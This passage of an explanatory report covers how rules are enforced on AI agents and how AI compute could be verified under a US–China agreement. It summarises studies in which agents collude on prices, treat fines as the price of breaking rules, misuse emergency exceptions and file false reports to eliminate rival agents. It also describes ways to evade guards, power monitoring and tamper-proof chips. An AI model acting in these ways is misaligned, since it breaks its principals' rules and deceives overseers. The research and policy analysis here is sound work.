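A written rule eliminated violations in POLIS but had almost no effect in the market. One likely reason is that agents gave up less by obeying in POLIS. An agent there could always ask for approval and get 9 points instead of 10, whereas a firm in the example gives up about a fifth of its profit in every round.

The rules also differed in clarity. POLIS forbade one recognisable action and named the alternatives. The market ban covered "artificially limiting your production to inflate prices above competitive levels". A firm can't easily tell whether its plan for the next round breaks this rule, and it also has an ordinary business reason to make more of the product that is cheaper to make. The same notice included an instruction to choose the quantities that maximised the firm's own profit, which firms could learn over repeated rounds.

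The two studies also used different models, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. The detailed rule in POLIS held at every level of temptation, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude too broadly that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. Even in the market, the ban lowered Grok-4 Fast's average collusion level from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

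### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can be worse than no fine at all. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty. Compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The smaller fine was less than the saving from breaking the rule, but that alone doesn't explain the drop, because the model had complied when no fine was mentioned. Mentioning the fine seems to have led the model to treat it as the price of breaking the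 rule. The economists Gneezy and Rustichini reported the same effect in 2000 at day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

The effect depended on the prompt's wording, although Okamoto and colleagues describe it as widespread. When the prompt gave the rule as a command, five of the 12 models still complied in every trial when the small fine applied, and only two complied in less than half of their trials. When the prompt only mentioned that the regulation existed, the small fine lowered compliance in half of the models. Adding an urgent deadline then reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Each of these figures rests on at most 25 trials, and nobody collected the fines.

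Telling agents about a limit can have a similar but weaker effect. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and none could receive more than 30. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 decisions when they did not know the limit, and in 23 of 512 when they did. A one-sentence instruction to request only what they needed reduced this to zero.

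### False reports against rivals

The market software could calculate its evidence from production figures. Violations of a ban on misleading advertising can't be calculated this way, so platforms often rely on their users to report them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what happens when those users are competing AI agents.

The researchers simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for customers and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers created some by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and others by instructing a model to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, a report immediately removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

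Bad agents used the reports to get rid of innocent competitors. The specially trained ones did so even though they were told only to report violations they observed and had not been trained to misuse reports. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake simulation, the trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing a fleet that overfished left more fish for everyone else. But agents instructed to win at all costs accused others so freely that most of the fleets were gone within three rounds.

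In Hurwicz's terms, the penalty system added a move to the true game. The designers meant the penalties to enforce the rules, but a competitor could easily use them against a rival.

Checking each report with a small language model helped in nearly every setting, but an agent whose report failed could file another. Ye and Steinhardt then tried removing agents for false reports. This gave the best results in several settings, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents sometimes make mistakes too.

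Their most reliable design gives each agent a reputation. In the basic version, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*), so a newcomer starts at two-thirds. The system checks a suspect only when the reputations of the agents that reported it add up to at least two-thirds. But an agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, its reputation is 12/23, or about 0.52.

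The improved version makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, ten false reports together count as 165, and the same agent's reputation falls to 12/178, or 0.07. This version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. It still relies on a language model to judge the reports, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the judge.

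Letting agents punish each other directly has not worked well either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public goods game in which agents could pay to penalise others. The option did not raise contributions at any model size tested, and some agents punished the most generous contributor.

### Which rules software can block

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes four conditions for enforcing a rule at the moment of action: software can detect the event before it happens, it is clear whether the rule allows it, blocking it would not disrupt the work too much, and reviewing it afterwards would be too late to help. The restriction on Alpha's file meets all four conditions, as do many rules that require approval. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of AI-assisted responses to security incidents, every violation involved one of two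 approval rules, and a software check reduced violations to close to zero.

Collusion fails the first condition because it appears only as a pattern over many rounds. Misleading advertising fails the second condition. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) likewise separates rules about data that software can check exactly from rules about meaning. Whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning, so a guard that enforces such a rule must rely on a judge that can be wrong.

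A guard can't reliably enforce even a clear rule if it lacks the relevant facts. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share a folder of introductory material with a new engineer. One file in the folder, with a harmless title, contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing the agent can see shows that the file is restricted. Each of five models committed a violation in at least 54 of 60 risky cases of this kind. A filter that examined only the content judged 68.8% of all cases correctly, while a guard with access to the company's records about its files and staff judged 93.0% correctly. Few companies are likely to keep records as complete as those in the test.

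Somebody must also turn written policy into code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to do this for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agents had the policy in their prompts throughout, but enforcing it with the resulting code cut the share of record-changing actions that broke it from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop, without reducing the number of tasks completed.

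Of the rules that the model first proposed, 37% of those for the airline and 13% of those for the shop could not have worked as written. One required the agent to verify a customer's identity before doing anything, which blocked the tools it needed to verify identity. Automatic checks caught errors of this kind. In another trial, a telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made during successful jobs.

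A guard that works as intended can also block legitimate actions. In a banking test, the guard allowed payments only to accounts that the customer had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. In a test based on workplace messaging, a correction that stopped the last successful attacks cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 57% to 14%.

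These drawbacks are a reason to allow exceptions, but agents can misuse exceptions too. The most common kind of violation that Lee and colleagues found in a sample was using an emergency option when its conditions were not met. The guard can check a condition that is recorded, such as whether an incident is open. Otherwise a person has to decide, and *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* recommends human review for ambiguous or high-impact cases. Okamoto and colleagues recommend it for rushed requests too, because every model they tested gave in to deadline pressure.

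All these guards depend on somebody controlling both the tools and the records. Anyone who can edit a file's original permission can still let the file out. The problem is harder between competing states, because each runs its AI on its own computers, where a rival cannot install a guard or tell whether one is switched on.

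## AI chips that prove what they computed

A government may be able to check what a rival's computers computed, even though it can't put a guard on them. Engineers can use a mathematical proof, a signed statement from secure hardware, or recomputation of a random sample to check a computation without trusting whoever ran it. Some researchers want to go further and build AI chips that block forbidden work.

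### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that a certain model gave a certain answer while keeping secret the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that works like a hash and ties the developer to those weights.
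2. It runs the model, records every intermediate result and commits to that record too.
3. It expresses the computation as equations between polynomials, which hold everywhere only if every step is correct.
4. The verifier picks random values, and the developer shows that the equations hold there.

A few random values are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* values. A single false step makes the two sides of an equation different polynomials, so they disagree at almost every value. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the values from about 2^124 possibilities and puts a false proof's chance of passing at roughly 1 in 10^31 per attempt. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and its own software, but not the chip, its maker or the developer.

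Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. The table gives timings from Solberg and, for the system zkLLM, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes the system of that name. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
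|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the length of text differ. Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's announcement from May 2026, put the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times, though for proofs that also keep the weights secret. Sable's proofs don't keep them secret, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable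 suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the answer.

A proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same result, but AI chips normally round numbers as they go, so the result can change with the order of the additions. The developer therefore has to run an integer version of the model, which doesn't always match the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Proofs also require more storage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, needs about 32 bytes per weight, or 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

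Training would matter more for arms control, but it is much harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof covering 512 tokens of training text takes 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and proving just one trillion at that rate, one batch after another, would take about 8,000 years. A verifier could therefore realistically ask for proof of only a small sample.

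### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation replaces the mathematics with a chip that vouches for its own work.

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that an approved party, usually the manufacturer, has signed its basic software.
2. The chip computes hashes of the programs, models and data that it then loads.
3. It signs these hashes with a secret key stored inside it.
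4. The verifier checks the signature against a list of genuine chips and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected.

Many chips can also encrypt data while they work on it, which hides it from the company that runs the data centre. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that this moves trust from that company to the one that made the hardware. A bank that rents servers may be happy with this, but a Chinese official may not be if the hardware comes from an American company.

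Attestation takes far less computing power than other ways of covering a whole computation, because the chip does the work only once. The main overhead is encryption. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 sends over its fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic with its memory would take 11%. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server, whereas large training runs use thousands of chips.

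The British government's AI Security Institute has used such hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety tests. The participants in that pilot were cooperating, but a developer with something to hide could attest to its permitted work and run forbidden work on the same chips at other times, using different software and no attestation.

### Recomputing a random sample

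A verifier can also check the work by redoing a small part of it. The developer first commits to a record of every step. The verifier then chooses some steps at random, and the developer hands over the inputs and outputs of those steps so the verifier can recompute them. The developer must commit before learning which steps were chosen, because otherwise it could do only those steps honestly.

If 1% of the steps in a training run are false and the verifier checks 300, each check has a 99% chance of missing the false steps. The chance that all 300 miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier catches at least one false step about 95% of the time. These odds hold for any long run, and in a run of a million steps the checks add 0.03% to the computation.

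Rarer cheating takes more checks to catch. The same confidence requires about 3,000 checks if one step in a thousand is false, and 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. If only one step in a million is false, 300 checks will almost certainly miss the cheating. Sampling therefore works well for enforcing a limit on training, where useful cheating involves a great many steps, but poorly for enforcing a ban on asking a model one dangerous question.

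*Towards Verifiable AI* applies a similar idea to a model's answers. Its system commits to a record of the whole computation of a model with 7 billion weights in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens small parts of the record, which the verifier checks in about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM needed more than six minutes to prove the same model's computation. But the faster system gives a weaker guarantee, and each check reveals some of the weights.

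The verifier has to trust the machine it recomputes on and allow for small rounding differences, which leaves some room to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer might also invent a record of training that never took place and make the sampled steps look right. It suggests recomputing on a small cluster that the two sides guard together. The verifier would supply the chips, and the developer would control what information leaves the cluster.

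Sampling detects cheating but does not prevent it, because the forbidden model may already exist by the time a check fails. Proofs and attestation alone have the same limitation.

### A chip with a guard inside

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build prevention into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design whose main parts are a tamper-proof enclosure and a guarantee processor.

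The guarantee processor is a small separate chip. In the strongest version, it sits on the only path for data and instructions to reach the AI chip, so it can monitor and block everything that goes in or out. It can also recompute a sample of the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would like it to compute as fast as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about half a percent of the chip's power.

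The enclosure stops the owner from removing or bypassing this guard. Sensors in its walls, such as a fine conducting mesh, detect attempts to break in. The device then erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements that others would believe. The device can also be designed to destroy the AI chip.

Owners could use flexHEGs only to prove what they had done, which would leave breaches possible. More ambitiously, the guarantee processor could block forbidden work, which is regimentation. Destroying the chip is meant to keep the block in force even if an owner openly abandons the agreement.

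An enclosure that keeps intruders out is awkward to cool and repair. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. If nobody may open an enclosure, its owner needs spare chips inside.

### Enforcing a limit on training

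Suppose an agreement forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Each chip performs only a tiny part of such a run, so the guarantee processors have to combine their counts. Each processor attaches its count to all the data its chip sends, and the receiving processor adds that count to its own records.

Each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, because a single running total could count the same operations twice. For example, if chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, B correctly reports a total of 3,000. A would then add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log for a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes. When the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processors halt the run.

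The developer could try to reset the count to zero by exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back disguised as new data. To prevent this, the processors would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or someone had registered its hash at least three months earlier. A developer could still reach 10^27 operations in ten instalments, but the nine waits between them would take more than two years.

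Choosing the limit is difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can now produce strong models with much less computing, so any fixed limit will need constant adjustment. The guarantee processor can count operations but cannot detect their purpose, such as whether someone using a model to search for software flaws means to repair or exploit them.

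### Tests since 2025

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped that flexHEGs would be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that outside engineers could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. A prototype already existed, but it measured only a chip's power use. Tests published since then also appear to cover only parts of the system, and the results for power measurement are discouraging.

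Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much secret work a developer could hide from someone reading its electricity meter. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which makes them useless on their own. By scheduling work to match the expected energy use, a developer could hide at least 41%. If the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the share fell to 5.9%, or the output of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

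*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has since taken similar measurements on the newer H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would give a verifier raw evidence about how known chips are used, but would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

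### Six layers instead of one

A flexHEG places a great deal of trust in one device. Baker and colleagues propose spreading it over six kinds of evidence.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work | The verifier may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
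| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work explains all the activity | Imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

They place flexHEGs mainly in the second layer. The separate devices in the second and third layers have an advantage over features in the AI chip itself because engineers can design them for security alone and fit some of them to existing chips. Chip companies, by contrast, are under pressure to prioritize speed and an early release.

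If each layer missed a given violation half the time and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. The three that rely on people, which governments could set up soonest, would together miss it 12.5% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a secret project run by a few trusted people could defeat all three at once. But the layers can also reinforce each other, because a state that wants to tamper with thousands of chips needs engineers, and one of them might talk.

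Automation could weaken the human layers, because as AI does more of the work of developing models, fewer people will be able to report violations. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. The technical layers could instead get stronger with time, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to get around them until much more research is done.

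### Finding the chips

All of these checks except the human ones depend on knowing where the chips are, which is difficult. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

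The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a means of checking their location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the best way to check a chip's location is to time a signal.

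Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore. A trusted server there sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. If the chip were in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds.

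Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that smugglers could route the messages through other computers. A detour can't make the signal arrive sooner, so this would fool a timed check only if the other computer could sign for the chip. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that people with physical access may be able to extract the chip's signing key. A computer in Singapore that held the key could then answer for a chip in Beijing. They propose recognising each chip by the individual characteristics of its hardware instead, which worked with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

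Tech Policy Press makes a stronger argument, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip that is in Singapore, where it should be, may be used by an intermediary with ties to China.

CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They expect location checks, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. They also stress that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. An arms agreement would also have to deal with chips that no exporter ever registered, including those China makes itself.

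### When the owner has the chip

People with physical access to secure hardware have defeated it many times. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed leading companies' security features. One expert told them the security community had broken every dedicated security module it had obtained. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago. Still, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures.

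This may not matter much for a company under domestic law, which would have to hide the work from its own staff and from inspectors, and which a court could punish. A state can keep the chips in its own buildings for as long as it likes, practise on spares and order its intelligence services to help. Its first success may be expensive, but if the same method works on every device, each further one could be cheap to break. Nobody has a good estimate of the cost of repeating the attack, so it is hard for a rival to rely on the enclosure alone.

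Inspections would help against a state that wanted to cheat secretly. If it had tampered with 1% of its chips, examining 300 at random would again reveal this about 95% of the time, provided that tampering left visible traces. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a state may need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of the system. Inspecting 300 of 100,000 chips would find that device 0.3% of the time. A state that was openly leaving the agreement would not care about traces, and only an enclosure that destroyed the chip in time could stop it.

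### Who could switch the chips off

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia says there are "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the American bill of that name, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch.

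The suspicion about the H20 is understandable, whether or not it is correct. If a chip can stop a training run at 10^26 operations, whoever controls its rules could also make it block a run from starting. When the chip is sealed and its design is secret, its owner can't tell whether it only enforces the agreed limit or also lets someone else shut it off.

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. Either could in principle hide a weakness in a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the processor's design to be open for anyone to inspect, perhaps building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open designs for security chips. But a published design can still contain a subtle flaw, and an inspector also has to check that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail,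 which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

If rival blocs did not trust a common design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would work only while the two processors agreed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. However, either could use its own processor as a hidden off switch by making it disagree with the other.

Control also depends on who holds the signing key. Today the manufacturer normally signs the basic software that a chip will accept, so the manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, can change what the chip does. The flexHEG proposal would require several parties to sign each update. If five states held keys and four signatures were enough, no single state could change the rules, but four could impose a rule that crippled the fifth state's chips. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect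 major powers to insist on a veto.

A veto has its own danger, because a state could use it to shut down everyone's chips, even if nobody had built an off-switch. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, because owners might otherwise never install a stricter update. A chip without a new set would then stop working, and a state with a veto could block the new set by refusing to sign it.

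Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies. If the parties couldn't agree on new rules, a majority of them, or even a single state, could extend the old ones. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. Alternatively, every chip could keep a permanent right to do small-scale work, which they compare to a bill of rights, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in that part of the software without the owner's consent. The sensors that destroy a chip after a break-in would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that no one could set them off remotely.

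The location checks that CSET studied raise the same question of control on a smaller scale. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That may ease American regulators' concerns about chip companies, but it would do little to reassure China.

The parties could also give up enforcement and use the devices only for verification. Nobody could then stop anyone else's chips, and an owner could always refuse to answer a question, though refusing would make the owner look guilty. The parties would again be relying on deterrence, with all its weaknesses, but Aarne and Petrie think this may be safer. They worry most about a state that secretly learns to defeat the guarantee on its own chips and then vetoes every change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound by limits that it no longer obeys. With verification alone, the rivals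 could drop the limits as soon as they found out.

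## A verified US–China slowdown of AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the American think tank IFP. By early October the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also called for slower development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

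The usual objection to a slowdown is that a country that slowed down alone would give its rival the lead. Checks that let each country see what the other is doing could address this objection, but only if both would rather stop than win.

### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

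Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more. With μ = 1, the risk of disaster is as follows.

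| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 50% | 0% |
| **Five teams** | 80% | 60% |

With more teams, each is less likely to win without cutting safety, so it has less to lose by doing so and just as much to gain. Greater hostility makes losing worse. Safety improves when μ is high, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with μ at 2 know neither team's capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that finds out it is weak compensates by cutting safety. If each knows both, the risk is 42%.

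In that last case the leader has to cut its safety until the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up can win only by going below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Losing to a leader that succeeds 60% of the time is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the runner-up does better by losing. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could choose full safety.

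Adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because a reckless winner then emerges only if every team is weak. The model also gives the teams no way to stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but note that secrecy can hinder the trust needed to reach one. Still, the result suggests that inspectors could make the race more dangerous if they tell two governments how close it is and leave both free to continue. It would be safer for inspectors to report whether each side is keeping to a limit and reveal as little as possible about how good its AI is.

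### Would either side stop?

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, a government that knows its rival has stopped gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. Verification doesn't change those payoffs, so it helps only if the rival can respond to a breach soon enough to take away the gain.

Now suppose that racing alone brings 2 instead of 5. Each side prefers to stop if the other stops (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. If a government thinks its rival will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so it stops when *q* is at least one half. Here verification could end the race just by raising *q*, without any penalty for racing.

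Which game the governments are in depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a government that races alone gets 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. Racing alone is then worth less than 3 whenever the chance of keeping control is below 60%. Two governments with the same weapons and the same rivalry could therefore be in different games if they disagree about the danger, with one in an assurance game and the other not.

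Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, which fits the assurance game. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, since China might not pause as well. His answer also fits the assurance game, but a government that intended to race whatever China did would have good reason to say the same.

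The side that is ahead may also expect its lead to become permanent. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks even a modest agreement, under which each side merely warns the other of large training runs, is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The side that is behind worries that it will never catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. That threat works as a deterrent only if China believes the United States would accept the cost of carrying it out.

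### What inspectors learn

States seldom agree to limit arms, even when both sides would save money by doing so. A state can dispel fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse such agreements because inspectors who can confirm compliance also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the monitor detects cheating often enough to deter it. In a simplified example without discounting, a secret weapons programme costs 2 and has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. Success is worth 100 more than the state would get if the deal collapsed, so the expected gain from cheating is 10 − 2 = 8. The deal saves the two sides 20 compared with a conflict, and the monitor offers all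 of it as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the programme succeeds, or if it fails and the monitor detects it. If the detection probability is τ, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which is at least 8, and so enough to deter cheating, when τ is at least one third.

A deal must also meet a security requirement. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitor will gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal. If that happens once τ exceeds 60%, any level between 33% and 60% will support the agreement. But if a successful programme were worth 200 instead of 100, τ would have to be at least 89%, and no level of monitoring would meet both requirements. Advanced AI may well be such a case, since the prize could be very large and the programme quick.

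More encouragingly, Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, arming secretly would be no different from arming openly, which the state could have done without a deal. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can design inspections that reveal compliance and nothing else.

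Their historical cases show how much harm a failure to do so can cause. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

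Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, which only inspectors could have checked. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few munitions it had. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials gave up on inspections "anytime, anywhere" and devised a sensor for one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

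These cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, and Vaynman herself argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. In such periods, states that expect deception take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. Washington and Beijing would presumably take this route.

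### From test bans to data centres

A large cluster of AI chips is easy to find, like a missile silo, because it needs a big building, cooling and a lot of power. But it can serve research, commerce and the military at once, so anyone who checks what it computes may learn things unrelated to the agreement. Daley's examples are how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work.

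He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to hand over less data. Opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. AI speeds this up because better analysis finds more in the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a state has to consider what its rival might learn from them years later.

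Nuclear test talks stalled in early 1963 over how many inspections a complete test ban required. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. This was true, but nobody knew how practical it was, and supporters and opponents each chose the assumptions that suited them.

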